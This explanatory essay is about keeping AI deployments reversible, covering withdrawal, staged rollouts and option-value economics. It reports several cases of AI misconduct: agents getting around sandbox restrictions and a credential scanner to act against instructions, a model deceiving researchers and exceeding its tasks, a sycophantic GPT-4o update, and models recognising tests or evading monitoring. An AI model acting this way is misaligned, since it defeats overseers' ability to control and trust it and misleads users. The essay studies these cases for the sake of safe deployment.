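# Designing AI deployments to stay reversible before anything goes wrong

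## What it means for an AI deployment to be reversible

An AI deployment is reversible if the people responsible for it can stop it, go back to what they had before, and cope with the consequences of doing so. Deployment means putting an AI model to use, whether by the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. Most safety work before a release aims to establish that the model is safe enough. Reversibility matters when that judgement turns out to be wrong. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) plans for cases where a dangerous model has passed testing, or a harmless one has become dangerous because users found new uses for it.

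### Models and who holds them

An AI model is, in practice, a large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs enormous quantities of text, images or code through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A product includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. OpenAI could take ChatGPT offline and still have the weights of every model in it.

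Whether a developer can undo a release depends largely on where the model's weights are. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the developer or its cloud partner keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a hosted model can send a fix to every user at once or stop answering requests. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, and Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. Websites that distribute the model can delete the files, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. Theft of a hosted model's weights could make its release similarly hard to undo, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

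An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks through software tools, such as editing a database, sending an email or buying something. Bad advice from a chatbot has little effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may act before anyone reads what it did. Agents therefore create more actions that somebody may later want to undo.

A developer's own staff usually use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in isolated environments. Once employees use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal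 messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. External deployment then adds many more users and uses.

Each move to wider use adds people who would miss the model and places where its effects may remain. Use by staff is the easiest to end, and it can reveal a good deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new tests.

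### Access, arrangements and effects

Undoing a deployment can mean ending access to the model, unwinding the arrangements people have built around it, or reversing the effects it has already had. These can be very different, as an ordinary case shows.

Suppose an online retailer has sixty people answering customers. In January it hands the job to an AI agent that runs on a hosted model and can look up orders and issue refunds. By March the retailer has let most of the team go, given up their office and stopped updating the manual it used to train new staff. In June it discovers that the agent has been wrongly telling some customers they can't return faulty goods.

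An engineer can end the agent's access in minutes by revoking a key, but then nobody is answering the customers. To restore the old arrangements, the retailer has to recruit and train people, find them desks and rewrite the manual, which could easily take until the autumn. Some customers have already acted on the agent's message by throwing the goods away and buying replacements from a competitor. The retailer can write to the ones it can identify and pay them some compensation, but it can't undo what they did after reading the message.

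Companies have been through milder versions of this. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI bot and rescinded the cuts weeks later, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. Quartz (2026) reports that the bot, which was meant to reduce the number of calls, had increased it. The bank could probably reverse the cuts so quickly because it noticed the problem early, and cancelling a redundancy is easier than finding a new employee. The payments company Klarna had presented itself as "AI-first" for years before its chief executive said that the approach had led to "lower quality". By then it was recruiting, as Ivanova (2025) recounts in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. Switching off a chatbot also doesn't remove a company's liability for what the chatbot has already told customers.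 Air Canada was held legally responsible for wrong information that its chatbot gave a passenger, a case that the trade publication CMSWire lists among the failures of automated customer service.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for completely undoing the effect of an agent's action: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or system undoing the action already has the power to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The retailer's refund records could meet all three if a refund is still pending inside its own systems. A message to a customer fails the third condition on delivery, however good the backups are. The retailer can then only compensate the customer, which leaves a difference from the earlier state that the customer may or may not accept.

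Reversing a change can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let a program edit small text files, had a second writer make legitimate changes afterwards, and compared ways of reversing the first edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the original text but erased the second writer's work. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but stopped when they overlapped. The files were artificial and the test was small, but restoring ordinary backups can cause the same problem. If the retailer restored its customer database from January, it would lose every genuine order since.

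### Rollback, withdrawal and recall

Rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model or system. It keeps the service running if that version still exists and still works with everything around it. Withdrawal ends access to a model for some or all users, and may be temporary, as with the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It interrupts the work the model was doing unless a person, an older system or another model is ready to take over. Recall means disabling or recovering copies of a model that other people already have, and nobody has a dependable way to do this for open-weight models.

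The EU's AI Act uses two of these words differently. In *Article 3*, "withdrawal" covers measures that keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" includes disabling a system that organisations are already using. A European lawyer might therefore call the retailer's loss of its hosted agent a recall, even though no copy of the weights left the developer.

O'Brien and colleagues list several steps that the developer of a hosted model can take between full access and complete withdrawal. The developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, remove features such as web browsing, or prohibit high-stakes uses. It can also keep the model running for customers such as emergency services and cut off everyone else. The most extreme option they list is destroying the model, which is irreversible.

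### How fast, how completely, at what cost and by whose decision

The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, which depends on how much of an action's impact would remain if the people behind it later regretted it and changed course. Some of the impact fades once they stop sustaining it, and some they can actively reverse. MichaelA was thinking about things like publicity campaigns, but the point also applies to AI deployments, whose reversibility has four dimensions.

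Speed is the aspect of reversibility that companies advertise. OpenAI has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

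How completely a deployment can be reversed depends on what people are trying to undo. A developer can end everyone's access to a hosted model, but a retailer that replaced staff with an AI agent can only partly restore its earlier arrangements, because some of its former staff will have found other jobs. A partial reversal may be enough. If the agent's refund tool is causing the problem, removing that tool fixes it without changing the rest of the service.

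Withdrawal cost is everything that people lose when a model is withdrawn: interrupted work, the labour of moving to something else, revenue, and in some cases the distress of users. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in certain industries, lead to deaths. The Washington Times (2026) reports a survey in which one in three employers spent more on restaffing than they had saved through AI layoffs, though the figure covers only employers that had rehired staff and is a poor guide to employers in general. If withdrawing a model would bankrupt a company, its deployment is not reversible in any useful sense, even if withdrawal is technically possible.

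Reversibility also depends on who can make the decision. The retailer can stop using the model, but only the developer can withdraw it from everyone, and the developer can do so against the retailer's wishes. An option that makes the deployment reversible for one of them is a risk to the other. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on institutional control over AI, describes what a justified complaint needs to change anything: a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply, and practical power to carry out the decision. An advisory panel does not meet that standard if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts or the deployment. A customer service manager at the retailer may have known about the wrong answers in April without having the authority to revoke the key.

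### Why the choice comes before release

Most of the ways to undo a deployment are easy to set up at the start. In January the retailer could have kept ten of its sixty people, continued updating the manual, and delayed the agent's refunds by a day. By June it has to put these measures in place in a hurry, while customers wait. Some measures can no longer be added at all, because they depend on a record of the earlier state made before the agent changed anything.

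O'Brien and colleagues make the same case to developers. They advise them to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction, who may order it and what customers will use instead. They also want contracts to say that the developer may restrict the model, so that customers don't assume it will always be available. Their two examples of easy withdrawals are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company pulled after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Galactica, which Meta pulled after three days because it fabricated information. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave once thousands of businesses depend on a model, but the expectation that developers will then hesitate to restrict it is plausible.

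People learn what a technology does by using it widely, but wide use also makes it hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Preparing to undo a deployment lets people still act on what they learn late, but it does not remove the dilemma, because nobody can foresee every fault.

A control that once worked can also stop working over time. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a group of AI agents running deliveries. Their supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it, because every dispatch needs a fresh route. Over time the agents learn to keep old routes and repair broken communication links. Deliveries speed up and everything looks normal. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, the control operates as before, but vehicles keep entering the closed region. The remedy is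 a gate that refuses any dispatch without current authorisation, which the supervisor must install and test before the old control stops working. This is a thought experiment with no data behind it, but it identifies a failure that routine performance figures would miss and that someone would have to test the control to find.

The stakes are highest for very capable systems. If a single failure could be final, developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try", with no chance to learn from a mistake. Deployments that people can undo might give developers many tries. Researchers disagree about whether people could still undo the deployment of a system capable of catastrophe.

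## Why the ability to undo a release is worth paying for

Keeping a release reversible costs money. If the retailer had kept ten of its sixty people after January, it would have paid ten salaries for work the agent was already doing. If the agent had never gone wrong, the retailer would have gained nothing from the expense. Economists have developed ways to price this kind of precaution, mostly by thinking about forests and factories.

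### Quasi-option value and real options

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland. It knows roughly what the crops will earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. Clearing is permanent, but if the government waits, it can learn more and still clear the forest later. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of clearing now with that of preserving forever, so it leaves out the benefit of deciding later with better information. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher identified it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, links it to three conditions: the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and waiting brings information.

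Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company should count the lost option as part of the factory's cost. This approach is called real options.

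Economists argued for years about whether quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value were the same. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes them. Quasi-option value is how much learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is how much the ability to wait and learn improves on the best choice available without it.

### A release over two periods

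Suppose a new model would earn its developer 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a net loss of 100 in the second period if it is still running. If the developer can't withdraw it, the release is worth 10 from the first period, plus 8 for the 80% chance of earning 10 again, minus 20 for the 20% chance of losing 100. The total is -2, so the developer shouldn't release the model.

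Now suppose the developer finds out after the first period whether the model is harmful, and can withdraw it at a cost of 15. The developer has a 20% chance of paying that cost, so the release is worth 10 + 8 - 3 = 15. The developer could instead hold the model back for one period, test it, and release it only if it is harmless. That is worth 8, because the developer gives up the first period's earnings.

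A developer that could wait should therefore pay up to 7 in advance for the ability to withdraw the model. If testing can't settle whether the model is harmful, the alternative is not to release it at all, so the developer should pay up to 15.

The 8 from waiting is also the quasi-option value, which is what learning adds for a developer that waits. Without learning, releasing in the second period would bring an expected loss of 12, so the developer would never release and would earn nothing. The Dixit-Pindyck value, which is how much being able to wait improves the developer's position, is also 8, because a developer that couldn't wait would do best not to release and would earn nothing. The two values differ if the possible harm is 60 instead of 100. Immediate release is then worth 6 even if it can't be undone, so the Dixit-Pindyck value falls to 2 while the quasi-option value stays at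 8. Someone deciding how much to pay for flexibility needs the Dixit-Pindyck value.

The ability to undo a release is worth less as the cost of withdrawal rises. At a withdrawal cost of 50, release is worth 8, no better than waiting. Above 100, withdrawal costs more than the harm it prevents, so the developer prefers to leave the harmful model running even though the off switch still works, and the value of release falls back to -2.

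This assumes the developer bears the whole loss. If it bears only 10 of the 100, and customers and bystanders bear the rest, it will leave a harmful model running to avoid a withdrawal cost of 15. Society then gets the -2 even though a cheap remedy was available.

The developer also has to notice the harm. If it does so with probability *d*, the release is worth 17*d* - 2, because detection reduces the loss from each failure from 100 to 15. Waiting is worth 8, so releasing is better only if *d* is above about 59%. A developer with an excellent off switch but poor monitoring should therefore wait, if its pre-release tests are good. The value of 8 assumes that those tests catch every harmful model. If they miss 40% of them, waiting is worth nothing.

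The example also leaves out any harm in the first period. If a harmful model does permanent damage of 35 before the developer withdraws it, releasing first is no better than waiting. The retailer's customers who threw away faulty goods suffered this kind of damage.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The example treats the chance of detecting harm and the cost of withdrawal as fixed. In practice both tend to rise as more people use a model, a dilemma that Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the two rise together because a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and organise their lives and businesses around it.

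In the two-period example, if withdrawal costs *c* and the detection rate is *d*, the release is worth 0.2 × *d* × (100 - *c*) - 2. The table applies this formula to a developer that can check the model only once, using invented detection rates and costs.

| When the developer checks | Chance of detecting harm | Withdrawal cost | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with few users | 30% | 5 | 3.7 |
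| Later, with many users | 60% | 30 | 6.4 |
| Once businesses depend on the model | 90% | 80 | 1.6 |
| At that same late stage, with a fallback in place | 90% | 15 | 13.3 |

An early check misses most of the harm, and a late one finds it when withdrawing the system is barely worthwhile. None of the first three rows reaches the 8 from waiting. The last row does much better because a fallback (a person, older system or other model that can take over the work) has kept the system easy to withdraw while people learned more.

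Collingridge similarly recommended putting less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping decisions easy to reverse and correct. He examined what makes mature technologies hard to change, including competition, long lead times and scale. The Collingridge dilemma is a tendency and could be weak for a particular product, but withdrawing a model does get harder as companies and individual users come to depend on it.

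### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who apply this reasoning to AI disagree about whether society should adopt it slowly or quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting it slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

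Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, an average of 20 years before disaster strikes if it is, and half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The dates depend on guesses about numbers nobody has measured, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

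In the main model, irreversibility is the only reason to delay adoption as a precaution. A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster, and that loss is proportional to the probability of getting stuck. If every sector could switch back instantly and for free, each should adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Making deployments easier to undo is therefore a substitute for delaying them, though an imperfect one because real reversals are neither instant nor free.

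Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods, like the example above, but harm can occur in both. The chance of discovering harm equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted, so nobody can learn about it unless someone uses AI.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%, but this limit rises to 40% if people can learn from the first period and stop. Between 25% and 40%, they accept an expected loss in the first period because what they learn is worth more than that loss. When adoption is irreversible, someone who already favoured AI should adopt more slowly, while a sceptic may want to adopt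 a little to find out whether it is harmful.

The two papers differ in how they assume people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge grows over time at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". When he adds it to his own model and makes adoption irreversible, he also concludes that adoption should be delayed, but lab learning gives no additional reason to wait if adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might speed up learning, which could justify trying AI in a few sectors first.

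Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Gans accepts that tests before release work well for things like drugs and building materials. They are worse at predicting how people will change their behaviour in response to a technology. AI in schools, for example, might discourage students at first and later give them better personal teaching. At OpenAI, limited use by staff of its model for long tasks exposed failures that tests had missed. This supports Gans on the need for real use, but it also suggests that a little use can reveal a lot. In his reversible case, the best choice is always full adoption or none because he assumes that discovery rises in proportion to use. A small trial is better than either if it reveals most of the problems.

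Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). They recommend that the regulator limit how far a technology can expand in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this approach gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how much it stands to gain. Their model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down, so the limit has to substitute for withdrawal.

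### When flexibility costs too much

For low-risk products, the ability to withdraw may not be worth much. If the chance of harm in the two-period example is 2% instead of 20%, being able to withdraw adds only 1.7 to the value of the release, so a fallback that costs 2 to maintain would waste money. A company that keeps spare staff for every minor use of AI is probably overpaying.

While a developer waits, people go without the product. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates this loss for a leading AI developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, then under the cheapest policy of the kind he studies, the developer spends 7.5 months on it before resuming development, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. If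 the research is less than 57% as productive, no policy can meet both requirements. Gan took his inputs from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the percentages are illustrative. But they show that a delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn or to fix something.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models have since taught people a lot without causing significant harm. That is some evidence that waiting would have delayed a lot of learning, but it doesn't show that the risk was small, since a dangerous decision can still turn out well.

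The year's limit in Gan's scenario comes from an estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies competing to develop a technology that could permanently end both their profits. When the danger is low, each company continues regardless of what the other does, but when it is high, each would stop if the other did. They stop in time if each can immediately see what the other is doing, but may race until disaster strikes if they find out slowly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a related result from people playing a simplified AI race, in which the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move.

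Competitors make waiting less attractive, but they also make withdrawal more expensive. If a competitor would take half of a late entrant's earnings, waiting in the two-period example is worth 4 instead of 8. If customers who leave during a withdrawal never come back, the cost of withdrawal might rise from 15 to 60, which would lower the value of a reversible release from 15 to 6. Releasing would still be worth more than waiting, but its advantage would shrink from 7 to 2.

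The case against waiting is clearest when only use can reveal the harm, because waiting is then worth nothing. A developer that is sure to notice the harm should release the model as long as withdrawal costs less than 90. If withdrawal costs 15, about a 12% chance of noticing the harm is enough to justify release. This situation favours release, but it also makes the ability to withdraw more valuable, because releasing without it loses money.

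A customer can often run a pilot instead of choosing between full deployment and waiting. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills and knowledge it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari is a venture investor and his model contains no data from real companies, but the condition is sensible. A pilot that uses cleaned-up data and hand-picked staff may teach the customer little about what will happen when everyone else starts using the system.

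## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a model to a small or closely supervised group, watches what happens, and then decides whether to admit a larger group, stop or go back. A customer's pilot serves the same purpose, and drug companies test medicines on successively larger groups of patients for much the same reason.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

Staging first became prominent in AI as a way of publishing weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading articles, so it published the weights of four increasingly large versions over nine months: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published samples of text from all four versions, so that others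 could practise detecting machine-written text before the largest version came out. OpenAI could have stopped the release at any point, but it could not have withdrawn the weights it had already published, because people kept the copies they had downloaded.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, later arranged the options for releasing a model along a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists six of them, starting with the most closed. A developer can keep the model entirely to itself, release it bit by bit, host it for users, offer it through a cloud service or an API (an interface for other software), let people download the weights, or make the model completely open. More open release gives outsiders more to study and build on, but leaves the developer with less control.

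For hosted models, "staged" is now used more loosely. The developer usually releases the same model at every step but changes who may use it, which features they get or how closely the model is supervised. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, describes a rollout that starts with small groups of outside users under strict monitoring agreements, then adds verified businesses, researchers with suitable credentials and finally the public. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, a developer that works this way can reverse every step if it keeps the earlier model ready to run.

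### From staff to the public

Most rollouts begin with the developer's own employees. The developer reads logs of what the model does on real work, looking particularly for attempts by the model to get around restrictions. A serious attempt should stop the rollout. Going back is simple because the developer controls every account and can switch its staff to the previous model.

OpenAI handled its model built for long tasks this way. Staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on took submissions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that restricted its outside access, then posted to GitHub. Another time, a security scanner blocked a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran.

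During the pause that followed, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, several weeks after it began restoring limited access.

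A staff-only stage is easy to undo, but it still carries risk. In this trial, OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other competitors on the benchmark had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. Risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body.

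Some models never get past internal testing. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI lost the launch it had planned for October, but it did not have to move any customers to another model.

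The next group is usually a few outside organisations, which use the model in ways that the developer's staff wouldn't think of. The developer watches for misuse, ways around the safeguards and problems that the partners report. If it finds something serious, it can revoke the partners' access or direct their requests to an earlier model. Partners who know that their access is provisional also have a reason to keep their old arrangements. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before the wider release of Claude Fable 5, and a government order interrupted that release in June 2026.

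This step can be very short. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* recounts. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had them. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Three days later a limited set of organisations had access, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying users would follow within days. OpenAI relied partly on other limits, such as training the model to refuse to write demonstration attacks and keeping it off for large business customers until an administrator switches it on.

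After releasing a new model to partners, a developer can keep the old version running and send the new one a small share of ordinary traffic, perhaps one conversation in a hundred. Since both versions serve similar users on the same days, the developer can compare their errors, complaints and ratings. If the new version does worse than a limit set in advance, the developer sends all new conversations to the old one. Unfinished conversations and half-completed agent tasks need more care, because the old version has to continue from whatever the new one wrote.

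At general release the new version takes all the traffic. The developer watches the same figures, and it also starts to hear from journalists and from users on social media. Going back takes longer at this scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented example. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, and it endorsed their doubts, their anger and their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timing:

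| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25 | OpenAI rolled out the update |
| Sunday, April 27, about 48 hours after full release | Staff concluded that the model was misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday | They changed the standing instructions that the model receives, which quickly reduced the problem |
| From Monday, April 28 | They restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

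ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback worked reasonably well, but the earlier stages of the release didn't. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the user data were positive, but those data measured approval, which flattery tends to win.

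A developer can also relax supervision in stages. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments. A doctor might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each one afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. During the first stage, the doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. After that, a patient may already be using the treatment when the doctor sees the mistake, which is tolerable only if the system is limited to a short list of low-risk treatments.

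### Why small stages are cheap to undo

If the online retailer had sent one enquiry in twenty to its agent, it could have kept 57 of its 60 staff answering customers. Suppose it receives 2,000 enquiries a day, and the agent gives wrong advice about faulty goods in one reply out of 200. In a week the agent would answer 700 enquiries and mislead three or four customers. Someone who read all 700 replies would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mistake. The retailer could then phone the misled customers and hand the agent's enquiries back to the staff the same afternoon. When the agent answers every enquiry, it misleads ten customers a day, or about 1,500 in five months, and the staff who could have taken the work back have left by then.

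A small trial limits the number of mistakes, and it is also easier to reverse because few people have rewritten their software, changed their habits or let colleagues go in response to the new model. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update within days, but when it removed GPT-4o itself later in 2025, some people had been using the model for over a year.

In the two-period example from the previous section, a developer that could check its model only once did worse than one that waited, unless it had a fallback. Now suppose the developer checks at all three points, and later checks would also find whatever an earlier one finds. It catches 30% of harmful models when withdrawal costs 5, another 30% when it costs 30, and another 30% when it costs 80. The release is then worth 0.2 × (0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 20) - 2 = 9.1, compared with 8 from waiting. About half of the benefit comes from the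 first check, even though it misses 70% of harmful models.

### How much a clean stage proves

A stage with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. After *n* uses without a failure, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that record is almost exactly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about -3.

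| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But after 10,000 conversations without a failure, a developer still can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion. In the acne example, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%.

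The rule also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, ten thousand apparently clean conversations give the same bound as a thousand with perfect monitoring, which is 0.3%. The GPT-4o update is an extreme case because sycophancy was common even in a small trial, but nobody was counting it, so more users would not have helped.

Conversations are also not always independent. Ten thousand conversations with the same 200 software engineers provide little evidence about how a model treats a suicidal teenager. When a failure depends on who is using the model, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of people than to the number of conversations, and should include only people similar to those who will use the model later.

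Some harms appear only after a stage has ended, however carefully the developer looks. A doctor can judge on the day whether an acne prescription is reasonable, but has to wait weeks to learn whether it worked. Similarly, code that a model writes in March may contain a security hole that nobody finds until the following year. Other harms appear only at scale, so a trial on 1% of traffic would miss them. Attackers put more effort into a model once it has millions of users, and a mistake that is harmless in one company's purchasing software could cause a shortage if a thousand companies' agents make it on the same morning.

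Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own sessions into tests and real use. It classified 99–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. This is a good argument for staging, because a small release consists of real use. Staging is less reassuring if a model can tell when people are watching it closely. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in situations where it tried to evade oversight.

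### Pressure to move on

Learning about rare failures takes time. If a stage handles 100,000 conversations a day, the developer needs a month without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million. If it moves on after three days without a failure, the bound is one in 100,000. It can collect evidence faster by admitting more people, but that exposes more people to any failures that occur.

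Developers are in a hurry to release models, which leaves little time for long stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and it had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. With launches a few weeks apart, a month-long stage would still be running when the next model was ready. Anthropic once pledged to pause in circumstances like those that led OpenAI to slow down Astra, but it abandoned the pledge in February 2026. The Next Web summarises Anthropic's reasoning as a concern that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals continued.

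Companies sometimes accept delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the launch was only weeks away. But both cases concern decisions made before release, when a delay is least disruptive. A developer that wants to keep to its later stages under commercial pressure should fix their length and stopping rules before it sees any results, because good early results make it tempting to move on.

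Some people doubt that hosted models need staging. Most new models are only slightly more capable than those already on the market, so a sudden release changes little. If a developer also tests for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error and monitors for misuse, a slow rollout seems to add nothing. The usual reply is that no developer yet does all of this well, and that even a small increase in capability could matter a great deal once models are close to being able to cause a catastrophe.

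Recent releases suggest that even updates that seem minor should be staged. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that no launch is "small". A minor update can change a model's behaviour a great deal without making it more capable. Capability can also jump from one model to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and the model it replaced scored 7.8%. Sending 1% of traffic to the new version first takes very little effort, though the sceptics are right that a month with selected partners would be excessive for every routine update.

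### Simulating a release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation can partly replace the early stages of a release. It takes past conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, deletes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehaviour. Nobody receives the replacements, so there is nothing to withdraw if they are bad.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The simulation's estimates of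 how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

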